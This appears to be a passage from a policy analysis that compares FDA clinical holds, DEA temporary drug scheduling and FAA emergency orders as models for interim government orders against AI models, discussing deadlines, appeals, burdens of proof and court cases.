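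A full hold stops every trial under the application. If a trial has not started, nobody may receive the drug. If a trial is under way, the sponsor may not enroll anyone new and should take current patients off the drug, unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A partial hold stops only some of the work, such as one trial or treatment beyond a certain length. OncLive's *FDA Places Partial Clinical Hold on Study Evaluating Emavusertib* describes a partial hold on a leukemia drug from Curis. No new patients could join the trial, but current patients who were benefiting could stay on the drug at 300 milligrams twice a day or less.

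### The sponsor has to satisfy the agency

FDA must make a finding before it imposes a hold, but the finding can be that information is missing from the file. According to FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, the agency's drug center uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a trial avoids unreasonable risk. The agency can therefore stop a trial without evidence that the drug is dangerous.

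The sponsor must then correct the deficiency or otherwise satisfy the agency. Once the sponsor asks in writing for the hold to be lifted and answers every issue in the order, FDA has 30 days to remove or maintain the hold and give its reasons. A partial answer does not start the 30-day period. Congress added FDA's duty to reply to the statute in 1997, as FDA explained in a notice about the new law.

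If FDA misses its deadline, the trial stays stopped, because the sponsor may not resume until the agency authorizes it. By contrast, a sponsor may start a new trial if FDA does not object in time.

If all the trials under an application remain on hold for a year, FDA may declare the application inactive. After five years of inactivity, FDA may terminate the application.

A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons for a hold can ask for reconsideration, but FDA's own staff handle the request. In a scientific dispute, the sponsor talks to the reviewing officials and can then ask for a meeting with their managers. It may bring its own experts and suggest that FDA invite outside ones, though FDA decides whether to do so. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints such as late replies. None of these steps has a deadline or involves an independent judge.

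FDA offers a formal hearing only when it wants to terminate an application. It must normally propose the termination, give the sponsor 30 days to respond, and offer a hearing if it rejects the response. If the trial poses an "immediate and substantial danger", FDA terminates first and offers the hearing afterwards. A sponsor whose trial has been on hold for a year has no right to a hearing, though it may have lost nearly as much as one whose application was terminated.

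Mallen, the suspended banker, was due a decision within 90 days of asking for a hearing. But he was losing a job he already had, while a drug sponsor is seeking permission to give people an unapproved drug. A company whose AI model is already lawfully on sale is in a position closer to Mallen's than to the sponsor's.

### How often holds happen and how long they last

FDA staff reviewed all 1,410 first-time applications that the agency's drug center received in fiscal year 2013, along with the letters explaining each hold. FDA had placed 125 of the applications, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. The rate was about the same for company and academic sponsors.

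Most of these holds were about gaps in the application. Problems with the trial plan contributed to 67 of the 125 holds, and in 62 of those nobody had seen a safety problem in people. The plan typically lacked a safeguard, such as a rule for when to stop giving a patient the drug. Manufacturing problems contributed to 60 holds, most often because the sponsor had not supplied certificates showing what was in the drug. Seven applications left out all or major parts of the manufacturing section. Animal testing was a factor in 39 holds, usually because the sponsor had done too little of it, though in about a third of these applications the tests showed toxic effects serious enough to rule out giving the drug to people.

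Within a year, 64 of the 125 applications had come off hold, after a median of 111 days and a range of 32 to 341. This median understates the typical hold because it excludes the 61 applications that had not restarted by the end of the year. Counting those, the typical wait was probably most of a year. The FDA staff concluded that the review does not substantially delay most applications. That is fair, since more than 95 percent of all 1,410 were active within a year, but the delay can be long for the small group of sponsors affected.

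Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) gives later totals, which include holds on trials already running. The drug center imposed 198 holds in 2012, 234 in 2018 and 380 in fiscal year 2022, of which 259 were full and 121 partial. At the biologics center, holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. These counts do not show how likely any one trial was to be held. Cell and gene therapy holds fell even though the field was growing. The responsible office had fewer than 400 applications in 2014 and 666 in 2020.

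Gene and cell therapy trials still seem to be placed on hold disproportionately often compared with trials of conventional small-molecule drugs. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reports this finding from a University of Southern California student's analysis of four years of holds. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics center, blamed inexperienced sponsors, applications missing key information, and his own center's workload, among other things.

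Another analysis covered 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that companies announced between January 2020 and December 2022. About 80 percent had ended by the close of the study, after an average of 6.2 months. That average again leaves out the holds that had not ended. The most common trigger was a patient's death or another harmful event, and FDA most often asked for a change to the trial plan. The sample is probably skewed toward serious cases, since companies tend to announce holds that matter to investors.

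The two studies describe different kinds of hold. A hold in the first 30 days is usually a request for missing information, made before anyone has taken the drug, while a hold on a running trial is more often a response to harm. The June order against Anthropic was more like a hold on a running trial, because it was based on a suspected danger in a product already in use.

Neither study measures how many holds were mistaken. A lifted hold is not evidence of a mistake, because the sponsor may have fixed a real problem. Sponsors complain that FDA stops trials too readily. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on the 29th day, and that some trials never come off hold, even after four or five rounds of questions. He thinks reviewers now demand evidence of effectiveness at a stage when they used to ask only about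 safety. Pink Sheet also describes a suspicion that FDA uses these questions to get more time because the deadline is so short. If so, the short deadline causes some of the holds, and any AI law that gives an understaffed agency a few weeks to decide would run the same risk.

In March 2023 the chair and senior Democrat of the House health subcommittee wrote to Marks about holds that his staff might have avoided by talking to sponsors. FDA then ran a pilot program in 2023 and 2024. Inside Health Policy (2025) reports that a study by current and former officials found the program reduced holds on gene therapies. One author of that study, Tull, Boehmer and colleagues' *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*, is Nicole Verdun, who ran FDA's gene therapy office, so the officials were partly assessing their own work.

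### Elevidys and the limits of a hold

A clinical hold applies only to trials. FDA's July 2025 dispute with Sarepta Therapeutics shows what happens when the agency is also worried about a related product already on sale.

Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. Patients receive one infusion of a modified virus that carries a working gene into their muscles. According to Pink Sheet, FDA stopped a trial of Elevidys in June 2018 and let it resume two months later. The agency allowed Sarepta to sell the treatment from June 2023.

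By the summer of 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and in June Sarepta stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. A third patient had died of liver failure in a Sarepta trial of a gene therapy for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy that used the same type of virus.

On July 18, FDA placed Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on clinical hold, citing an unreasonable and significant risk to participants. Sarepta had to comply with the hold. FDA also asked the company that day to stop all shipments of Elevidys, but Sarepta refused, arguing that its data showed no new safety problem in patients who could still walk.

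On Monday, July 21, Sarepta changed its mind and said it would pause shipments from the close of business the next day. On July 28, FDA recommended that it resume shipments for patients who could walk. The agency had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that it was unrelated to the treatment. Shipments for patients who could not walk remained suspended. In November 2025, FDA removed these patients from the approved uses and required a warning about liver failure, of the most prominent type it uses.

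FDA could have taken binding action instead of making a request. Its regulations let it suspend the license of a biological product, such as a gene therapy, if it has reasonable grounds to revoke the license and sees a danger to health. Sarepta agreed to the request after resisting for only one weekend. A company that needs FDA's approval for its other products cannot easily defy the agency for long, even when it is legally free to do so. OpenAI faced similar pressure when officials asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

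The request also turned out to be broader than necessary. On July 28 FDA returned to the arrangement Sarepta had in place before July 18, under which only patients who could walk could receive Elevidys. By FDA's own later judgment, the pause was a mistake for those patients, though a reasonable one while the agency was still investigating a child's death. It also caused relatively little disruption. Each patient receives Elevidys only once, so the six-day pause postponed some treatments but didn't interrupt any. Taking an AI model offline for six days, by contrast, interrupts everyone who uses it.

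FDA's reasoning partly resembled the government's case against Anthropic. A death in a trial of another product raised doubts about Elevidys because both products used the same virus, much as officials distrusted Fable 5 because it shared a model with Mythos 5. But FDA already knew of two deaths from Elevidys itself, which is much stronger evidence than the security flaws in Amazon's report.

### Vanda's year in court

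A sponsor can also sue over a hold, and the main example shows why few would want to. Vanda Pharmaceuticals was developing tradipitant for gastroparesis, a condition in which the stomach empties too slowly. According to the government's brief in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA* (2025), the agency allowed a four-week human study in 2016, based on short studies in dogs and rats. In April 2018 Vanda asked to extend the trial by 52 weeks. FDA wanted a nine-month study in a non-rodent animal before it would let people take the drug for more than 12 weeks. Vanda declined, and in December 2018 FDA imposed a partial hold on longer trials.

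Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2019) argued in its complaint that FDA had never found that tradipitant posed an unreasonable risk and was treating a non-binding international guideline as law. It also objected to the killing of dogs, which it considered needless. The argument about risk was difficult to make because FDA can impose a hold when it has too little information to assess risk.

Vanda sued on February 5, 2019. In March the judge sent the matter back to FDA at the agency's request and paused the case for 45 days. Vanda wanted the judge to lift the hold in the meantime, but it stayed in force (Koblitz 2019, *A Doggone Shame for Vanda*). FDA then reached the same decision, with "significantly more explanation" (FDA Law Blog 2020, *Paw Shucks*). The agency wrote that the existing animal studies showed troubling signs of toxicity, and that it needed to know whether these grew worse with longer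 use.

Judge John Bates ruled for FDA on January 31, 2020, just under a year after Vanda sued. Mezher (2020), in *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit*, describes the judge's reasoning. Courts normally judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and Vanda argued that FDA had invented its justification afterwards. Bates found that the right officials had made the new decision and that it properly expanded on the original one. He also found that FDA had cited its regulations as the legal basis for the hold, even though some of its comments had made the guideline sound mandatory. When Vanda complained that FDA had added only studies that helped its own side, Bates replied that Vanda had deliberately passed up the chance to submit its evidence to the agency.

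The judge deferred almost entirely to FDA on the science. When Vanda argued that FDA had not shown that dog studies predict effects in people, the judge answered that the law on drug testing already assumes that animal results do. According to FDA Law Blog, it is "almost impossible" to overcome this kind of deference without clear error or malfeasance. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the courts' deference to agencies on what statutes mean but left deference on factual findings largely unchanged.

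The lawsuit lasted longer than the nine-month dog study that FDA had asked for. Vanda might have learned about long-term safety sooner by doing the study, but it would have had to concede the principle it was suing over and kill the dogs.

Other disputes ended faster because FDA changed its position. Regenxbio sued in November 2019 over holds on a gene therapy for eye disease, arguing that FDA had given no reasoned explanation, and FDA removed the hold in January 2020, according to Pink Sheet. Vanda had more success against a later partial hold, which limited a motion sickness trial of tradipitant to 90 doses. In a settlement that Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2025) announced on October 1, 2025, FDA agreed to re-examine the hold by November 26, and Vanda agreed to drop its lawsuit over it.

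American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* reports that leaders of FDA's drug center re-examined the hold. In about two months, they concluded that it was unnecessary. They accepted Vanda's view that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction and not a chronic condition, so the six-month dog study FDA had wanted was not needed. FDA lifted the hold by early December and approved the drug for motion sickness at the end of that month. Vanda went back to court in April 2026 over another partial hold, on long-term study of the same drug in gastroparesis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026).

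Vanda gained more from a deadline and a new set of reviewers than from a year of litigation, though pressure from its second lawsuit may have helped bring them about. A company facing an interim order on an AI model could likewise benefit more from a quick review by officials who did not issue the order than from the right to sue, particularly if judges defer to the government's testers as Bates deferred to FDA.

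### Applying the procedure to AI models

The procedure's information requirements would transfer most easily to AI. AI developers, like drug sponsors, know most about their own products. A duty to report a serious jailbreak or incident within 7 or 15 days would give a regulator better information than a phone call from a competitor or investor. Written reasons within 30 days would also have helped Anthropic, though a month is a long time for a company whose main product is offline. FDA can take a month to explain a hold partly because a drug still in trials usually has no customers.

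FDA does not publish its hold letters, because the applications contain trade secrets, and the public usually learns of a hold from the company. This secrecy is tolerable when the sponsor can tell each affected patient what happened. A released model has millions of users, and a hospital or software firm that depends on it cannot plan without knowing why it went offline and what has to happen before it returns. Regulators would have to publish at least a summary of the order, and could leave out details that might help attackers.

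The number of people also affects who can keep access. A trial has a list of enrolled patients, each under a doctor's care, and FDA can let those who are benefiting continue. A developer often knows little about its users, as Anthropic found in June. A partial hold could therefore more easily restrict what a model does than who uses it, for example by disabling long-running cybersecurity tasks for everyone.

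A clinical hold protects patients who agreed to take an experimental drug, whereas the likely victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model have not agreed to any risk and may never have used the model. This strengthens the case for acting early, but evidence of harm is harder to get because no doctor is monitoring the potential victims.

FDA's 30-day wait before a trial is better suited to an unreleased AI model, because a hold would interrupt nobody's use, as was true of most of the 125 holds from 2013. American law sets no such wait for AI, though OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 somewhat resembled an early-phase trial, since a small known group tried the product before everyone else.

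Putting the burden on the developer is the hardest feature of clinical holds to copy for AI models. FDA told Vanda that a nine-month study of a recognized kind would end its hold, and a sponsor with a missing certificate can supply it. No equivalent study exists for a frontier model, because testers can show that a particular jailbreak no longer works but not that nobody will find another. If a developer had to satisfy a regulator that its model was safe, with no agreed test and no end date, an interim order could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding to impose one. To be workable, the order would have to name the test the developer must pass for the restriction to be lifted.

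## Temporary bans on new drugs of abuse

Temporary scheduling, an emergency power in drug law, is the clearest American case of classifying first and reviewing later. It lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) put a new substance under the strictest controls in the law 30 days after announcing that it intends to. The controls lapse after two years, or three at most, unless the government completes a full review and confirms them. A clinical hold, by contrast, has no end date, and the sponsor has to make the case for lifting it.

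### The test and the timetable

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for substances with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. Making, selling or possessing these substances outside approved research is a crime.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) cannot normally add a substance to the federal schedules of controlled drugs by itself. The Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991) describes the ordinary procedure. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) evaluates the science, and DEA cannot schedule the substance if HHS recommends against it. DEA must weigh eight factors, take public comments and offer a hearing, and anyone harmed by the result can appeal to a federal court. In the early 1980s the process typically took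 6 to 12 months. Traffickers used the time to sell "designer drugs", versions of banned drugs that chemists had altered just enough that the schedules did not cover them.

Congress added the emergency power in 1984. Under section 811(h) of title 21 of the US Code, DEA must find that listing a substance in Schedule I is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers only three of the eight factors:

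- the substance's history and current pattern of abuse;
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse;
- what risk, if any, the substance poses to public health.

DEA can leave out the other five factors, which include the drug's pharmacological effect, the state of scientific knowledge about it, and whether it causes dependence. Assessing those takes laboratory work, while police, customs officers and poison centers can help assess the remaining three. The test therefore depends on evidence that people are already abusing the substance. A similar AI law would let a regulator act on reports of real misuse before anyone had finished testing what a model could do. The June order against Anthropic was closer to the reverse, since it rested on a suspected ability and no confirmed misuse.

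The Supreme Court noted that DEA must also make the usual Schedule I findings. However, missing information can satisfy part of that requirement. When DEA moved to temporarily ban the herbal drug kratom in 2016, it inferred that kratom had no accepted medical use because FDA reported no approved drugs or trial applications for it.

Before issuing a temporary order, DEA must publish its grounds in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), notify HHS, and wait 30 days. It must consider any comments from HHS, but HHS cannot veto the order. DEA's kratom notice, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2016), argues that the public has no right to comment at this stage. A temporary order can place a substance only in Schedule I, even if the full review might later justify a less restrictive schedule.

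The order lasts two years, and DEA can extend it by up to one year if it has begun the ordinary procedure. Congress originally allowed one year plus a six-month extension and later doubled both. The statute bars courts from reviewing a temporary order directly.

### Touby v. United States

In October 1987 the DEA issued an order, without a hearing, that temporarily made 4-methylaminorex, a designer drug known as Euphoria, a Schedule I drug. While the order was in force, agents with a search warrant found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A jury convicted the couple of making Euphoria and conspiring to make it. They received sentences of 42 and 27 months, according to the Third Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Touby*.

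The Toubys argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its power to define crimes to the Attorney General, who had passed it to DEA. Congress may let officials fill in the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was such a principle, but said that criminal law required more specific guidance. In May 1991 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute without deciding whether they were right about criminal law. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the statute would pass even a stricter test, because it required the Attorney General to weigh the three factors, give notice, consider HHS's comments and make the Schedule I findings.

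The Toubys also objected that one official could both ban a drug and prosecute people for making it. HHS's veto prevents this under the ordinary procedure. O'Connor answered that the separation of powers concerns the three branches of government, and that Congress may divide work within the executive branch as it likes. That settles the constitutional question, but the arrangement may still be unwise, because an enforcement agency that acts alone has nobody to catch its scientific errors until the full review.

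Lastly, they argued that nobody could check whether DEA had obeyed the statute if courts could not review its orders. The Court replied that the bar on review only postponed a challenge, for up to 18 months, until DEA issued a permanent rule that could be appealed. Meanwhile, anyone facing criminal charges under a temporary order could challenge the order as a defense. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a concurrence joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, called the opportunity to raise that defense "essential to the result".

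A court can hear a challenge while the temporary order is in force, but only from someone the government has charged with breaking it. A person who obeys has to wait for a permanent rule, which can take three years now that Congress has doubled the term. If DEA lets the order lapse without issuing a permanent rule, that person has nothing to appeal. This matters little to people running secret laboratories, who would not seek permission anyway, but it would matter a great deal to an AI company, which would have to stay offline for years or commit a crime to get before a judge.

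### Two inactive drugs and a deadline

On October 29, 1985, DEA announced temporary controls on eight chemical relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. According to DEA's *Correction of Code of Federal Regulations* (2010), the agency acted because the substances had turned up on the illicit market, their structures resembled those of controlled drugs, and DEA thought they would probably have similar effects. DEA often had no biological data at this stage, because nobody had studied the substances and there were no samples to study.

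DEA then paid for tests at the University of Michigan Medical School and the Medical College of Virginia. Most of the eight had the addictive potential DEA had expected, but benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl were "essentially inactive, with no evidence of abuse potential". They were most likely leftovers from the manufacture of other fentanyls, which would explain why they appeared in street samples. DEA left the two out when it extended the order, and their controls lapsed after one year, on November 29, 1986.

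The deadline was a major reason the mistake was corrected. To keep any of the eight under control, DEA had to start the ordinary procedure within a year and finish it within 18 months, and it cited these limits as a reason to get test results quickly. An open-ended order would not have created that pressure. The mistake probably did little harm, since few people can have had a lawful use for an inactive by-product, although anyone caught with it that year risked prosecution for a Schedule I drug.

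DEA also forgot to delete the two substances from its published regulations when the order ended, and corrected the text only in June 2010. For more than 23 years, anyone who looked up benzylfentanyl would have read that it was a controlled substance. An interim order that lapses without notice can keep deterring people, so a law that provides for lapse should also require the regulator to announce the lapse.

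A lapse can also leave a dangerous drug uncontrolled. DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025), a chronological list, shows that DEA made the controls on five of the other six substances permanent in May 1987, when the extension ran out. Control of the sixth, beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl, expired that month, although DEA had already proposed to control it permanently. DEA did not list it again until January 1988, after a gap of seven months.

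DEA has temporarily scheduled more than 100 substances since 1985, and its list marks only one other, TFMPP, as having ended without permanent control. DEA banned TFMPP in September 2002 and released it in March 2004. The true number may be higher, because some entries show no final outcome and others are still pending. Mistaken orders still seem rare, probably in part because DEA usually picks close relatives of known drugs that are already on the street. The low figure also carries some weight because HHS's evaluation is binding, so DEA does not make the final scientific judgment alone. AI regulators would start with much less experience of which warning signs are reliable.

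### Kratom

Kratom is a Southeast Asian plant that people take as a stimulant or painkiller, or to ease withdrawal from other opioids. In 2016 Americans could buy it in smoke shops and online. On August 31 of that year, the DEA announced that it would temporarily schedule the plant's two main active compounds, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine.

The notice presented evidence under each of the three factors. Calls to poison centers about kratom had risen from 26 in 2010 to 263 in 2015. Officials had seized or were holding enough kratom at the ports to make more than 12 million doses. DEA also counted 30 deaths. Nine were in Sweden and involved a single product, five were reported in the scientific literature, and laboratories had found kratom's compounds in the body in the other 16.

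The case was weaker than it appears from these numbers. Finding a compound in a body shows that the person took it but not that it killed them, and in about a third of the poison-center calls, the person had taken something else as well. Twelve million doses were seized, while poison centers received a few hundred calls a year. This suggests that kratom was widely used with comparatively few reported harms, though the comparison is rough because poison centers hear about only some cases and the seized kratom never reached users. DEA acknowledged that people were treating their own pain and opioid withdrawal with kratom, and counted this as misuse.

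The urgency is also questionable. DEA wrote to HHS about its plan on May 6, and HHS replied on May 18 that it had no objection. DEA did not publish the notice until the end of August, when it said that any further delay for public comment would be impracticable given the "manifest urgency" of the hazard.

The public commented anyway. *DEA Backpedals on Plan to Outlaw Botanical Kratom* (Long, 2016), in the trade publication Natural Products Insider, described pressure from both Congress and the public. On October 13 DEA withdrew the notice, which *Ut Oh … Not So Fast … DEA Withdraws Notice of Intent* (Palmer, 2016) called "unprecedented in recent memory". According to the Federal Register's *Withdrawal of Notice of Intent to Temporarily Place Mitragynine and 7-Hydroxymitragynine* (2016), DEA wanted to consider the comments it had received and had asked FDA to speed up its scientific evaluation.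 It accepted further comments until December 1, seven weeks later, which was less than half the time between its letter to HHS and the notice.

DEA did not concede that kratom was safe, and it kept the option of issuing a new notice. Neither compound appears on its list of scheduling actions up to November 2025. The withdrawal may have prevented a mistaken order or left a real danger in place, and the evidence DEA published in 2016 is not enough to tell which.

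The 30-day notice stopped the kratom order, since no court could have reviewed the order directly. Kratom also had many users who were willing to complain in public, whereas nobody lobbied for thenylfentanyl. An AI model on general release has even more users, and Anthropic's users got no warning in June. But thirty days' warning also gives kratom sellers time to sell off their stock, and it would give everyone who wanted a dangerous open-weight model time to download it.

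### Banning a class before testing its members

Between July 2015 and February 1, 2018, DEA issued temporary orders against 17 relatives of fentanyl, in eight batches. Chemists could invent new ones faster than DEA could list them. On February 6, 2018, DEA put a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I at once.

DEA defined fentanyl-related substances by chemical structure. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change, such as swapping a particular ring of atoms for another or attaching certain small groups at certain places. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the class contains thousands of chemicals, and that the effects, potential for abuse and medical value of many are unknown. Prosecutors could already treat an unlisted chemical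 as a Schedule I drug if it resembled a controlled one and the maker intended people to consume it, but DEA considered this less effective in practice than listing the substances.

The class order fits the statutory test awkwardly, because all three factors concern abuse and its consequences, and a chemical that nobody has yet sold has no pattern of abuse. The argument for the order had to be about the class as a whole. Enough of its members had proved dangerous to justify concern about the rest, and one could easily be replaced with another, so waiting for each new one would mean always acting late.

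The more serious difficulty came when the order's two years ran out. A permanent rule requires evidence about a substance's effects, and a lack of evidence appears to have kept DEA from making the ban on the class permanent by the ordinary route. DEA and HHS officials asked Congress to do it instead. Congress extended the temporary order on February 6, 2020, and then several more times. In July 2025 President Trump signed the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), which put the same class in Schedule I permanently. The emergency order had lasted more than seven years, and most of the class had never had the review that was supposed to follow.

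DEA reviewed some members individually, and by September 2025 it had moved 31 of them out of the class and listed them by name in Schedule I. That is about four a year, from a class of thousands. All 31 stayed in Schedule I, but DEA presumably chose substances that had already turned up in seizures, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

The best direct evidence about inactive relatives of fentanyl is still the 1985 order, which covered eight substances, two of which had no effect. Those two would fall outside the 2018 definition, because each has a shorter link between one of its rings and the rest of the molecule, and shortening that link is not one of the five changes. They show that a small change to fentanyl can eliminate its effect, so some of the thousands of substances in the class are very likely inactive too, but we cannot tell from these two how many.

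Critics say the definition is also too narrow, because it leaves out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. DEA's list gives this some support. In August 2020 DEA temporarily scheduled isotonitazene, which belongs to a different family of synthetic opioids called nitazenes. By October 2025 it had temporarily scheduled 19 nitazenes, a few at a time, much as it had once done with the fentanyls. The class order did not stop this shift to nitazenes, though it may not have caused it.

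Congress considered defining the class by effect in the Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act of 2019, which would have covered every substance that activates the mu opioid receptor, the part of a nerve cell through which morphine works. This definition would have excluded inactive chemicals and included the nitazenes. But someone would have had to test a substance to know whether it was illegal, whereas a chemist can apply a structural definition just by looking at the molecule's structure.

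Regulators face the same choice if an order against an AI model also covers its variants, as orders under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified and derived models. They could define variants by descent from the banned model, which is easy to apply but would catch harmless versions, such as one that its developer had retrained to remove the dangerous ability. If they instead defined variants by ability, they would have to test each one.

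### Getting a harmless member out

In 1985, a temporary ban expired if DEA could not make its case in time. Under the HALT Fentanyl Act, an inactive fentanyl-related substance stays in Schedule I until DEA completes the ordinary procedure for that chemical or Congress intervenes. Several rival bills, including the SAFE, SIFT and TEST Acts, would have created a faster way to remove substances found to pose little or no risk. The SAFE Act would also have let courts resentence people convicted over a substance that DEA later released or moved to a lower schedule. Congress left both provisions out of the HALT Fentanyl Act and expressly applied mandatory minimum sentences to certain offenses involving fentanyl-related substances.

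When an order covers a class of mostly unstudied chemicals, the controls also make it harder to find out which ones are harmless, because they restrict people who could correct the order's mistakes. Anyone who works with a Schedule I substance needs a DEA registration and must follow security and record-keeping rules. In its kratom notice, DEA warned that the controls would extend to research, teaching and chemical analysis.

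Congress responded to this problem in the same law that made the ban permanent. The law created a faster procedure for research that certain federal departments fund or conduct, or that FDA has allowed as a drug trial. A scientist already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can begin such research on a new Schedule I substance 30 days after notifying DEA. For a scientist without that registration, DEA must grant one or begin formally refusing it within 45 days. Colleagues at the same institution no longer always need their own registrations. Congress also told the Justice Department's inspector general to report within a year on fentanyl research under the faster procedure.

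Another provision lets scientists who are already studying a substance when DEA adds it to Schedule I continue their work, as long as they apply for permission within 90 days. If DEA moves to refuse and the scientist requests a hearing, DEA must hold it within 45 days. But this protects only people who already hold a Schedule I registration. A botanist studying an uncontrolled plant like kratom would probably not have one, and would have to stop if DEA added the plant to Schedule I.

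The June order against Anthropic had no such provision, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while still evaluating them. An interim order on an AI model could name the testers who keep access from the first day. This would be easier than for drugs because the developer controls every account.

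## Aircraft groundings and emergency certificate orders

A pilot who loses a license to an emergency order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can have an outside judge rule within five days on whether there was an emergency, whereas someone who obeys a temporary drug ban may wait three years for a court to consider the ban. The five-day review covers certificates, which are the licenses the FAA issues to pilots, mechanics and airlines. The FAA can also ground every aircraft of a certain type, regardless of who flies them and without accusing any pilot or airline of wrongdoing. Airlines that object to a grounding normally have to petition a federal appeals court, and they have 60 days to do so under the U.S. Code.

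Both powers depend on the judgment of the Administrator, who heads the FAA. A statute quoted in the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) lets the Administrator act immediately on "the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety. No court or other agency has to agree beforehand.

### Orders against pilots and operators

The U.S. Code normally requires the FAA to tell certificate holders its allegations and hear their answer before suspending or revoking a certificate. In an emergency, the FAA must still give its reasons but can act without waiting for an answer. The holder must then stop work immediately and, unlike in an ordinary case, cannot resume during an appeal.

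The most detailed figures come from GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998), a study by Congress's auditors. In fiscal years 1990 to 1997, the FAA closed 3,742 cases begun with an emergency order, about 3 percent of its enforcement cases. Nearly 60 percent of the orders took away a pilot's license or the medical certificate needed to fly. Only 118 were against airlines, air taxis, airports and other operators.

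The FAA often took months to issue these emergency orders. Half came more than 132 days after it learned of the violation, and 14 percent took more than a year. Only 4 percent came within 10 days. FAA officials explained that inspectors often cannot tell how serious a case is until they have investigated it. That probably accounts for some of the delay, but the delay still left people free to keep working for months before the FAA decided they were too dangerous to be given a hearing before an order took effect.

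In 1990 the FAA also broadened what it treated as an emergency, deciding that people who had shown they were unqualified for a certificate should generally lose it immediately rather than after a long appeal. Emergency revocations rose from 184 that fiscal year to between 264 and 382 in each year that followed. Regional offices applied the policy very differently. The median wait for an order was 56 days in the Central region and 253 in the Eastern. The Southwest region began 38 percent of its certificate actions with an emergency order, compared with 14 percent in the Southern region.

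A single examiner who had not tested mechanics properly accounted for part of the Southwest's high figure. The FAA called nearly 200 mechanics back for another exam and suspended those who failed it or did not take it. Those suspensions were unusually easy to end because a mechanic only had to pass the exam.

### The five-day review

Before 2000, a pilot had no quick way to challenge the FAA's claim that a case was an emergency. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* describes the case that persuaded Congress to provide one. In 1992 FAA inspectors watched Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot, perform in Oklahoma City. Two months later they reported that his flying was badly flawed and that he seemed frail. Doctors who examined Hoover found him fit, but the FAA grounded him in April 1993, and two doctors who had never examined him backed the decision.

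The law that followed sends the dispute to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is best known for investigating crashes and is independent of the FAA. A drug company that contests a clinical hold, by contrast, has to ask FDA's own staff to think again. The statute and the board's current rules in the eCFR set this timetable:

- The certificate holder has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask the board to review the emergency. The board cannot extend the limit.
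- The FAA has two days to reply.
- Within five days of the request, one of the board's administrative law judges rules on it in writing, without a hearing. If the judge finds no emergency, the order is on hold and the holder can work until the appeal is over.
- Within 30 days of the appeal, a judge holds a hearing on the allegations themselves. It typically lasts one or two days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, and the judge announces a decision at the end.
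- If either side then appeals to the full board, the board must decide within 60 days of the original appeal.

Lawmakers have proposed a 48-hour appeal for AI shutdown orders, like the one for FAA emergency orders. The FAA appeal is fast because the judge assumes that everything the FAA alleges is true and decides only whether air safety would probably suffer if the certificate holder kept working during the appeal. A serious enough allegation can therefore keep the order in effect even if it is false.

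AVweb gives the example of Baird, a dispatcher for Continental Airlines. In 2000 the FAA audited the university where she had trained and found that its records did not prove she had completed the required hours. She promptly sent the FAA certified details of her training, heard nothing for five months, and then received an emergency suspension. The board's chief judge, William Fowler, called the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the emergency because he had to accept the FAA's claim that her qualifications were unproven.

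Fowler also ruled that an emergency need not be recent. The FAA revoked the license of a pilot, Esser, about 17 months after he had allegedly made 13 paid flights without a current medical certificate. He had since renewed the certificate. The judge reasoned that the word could describe "situations of a serious nature, without regard to time sensitivity".

Pilots' unions and aviation businesses asked the NTSB to drop the assumption that the FAA's facts are true. Some wanted the judge to consider how long the FAA had known about the problem. The Transport Workers Union suggested using the courts' test for temporary injunctions, which would require the FAA to show that it was likely to win. The NTSB (2012) kept the assumption, mainly because it could not hold a hearing and write a reasoned decision in five days. It had four judges for the whole country and did not trust telephone hearings for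 judging witnesses' credibility. By 2026 it had three judges and a vacancy for chief judge.

The board did agree that judges must consider relevant evidence about the danger itself. In one case the FAA accused a pilot of refusing a random drug test by leaving before it was finished. The pilot showed that he had passed a breath test and a drug test that he paid for at the same facility within about three hours. The judge accepted this as evidence that he was no immediate threat and let him fly during his appeal.

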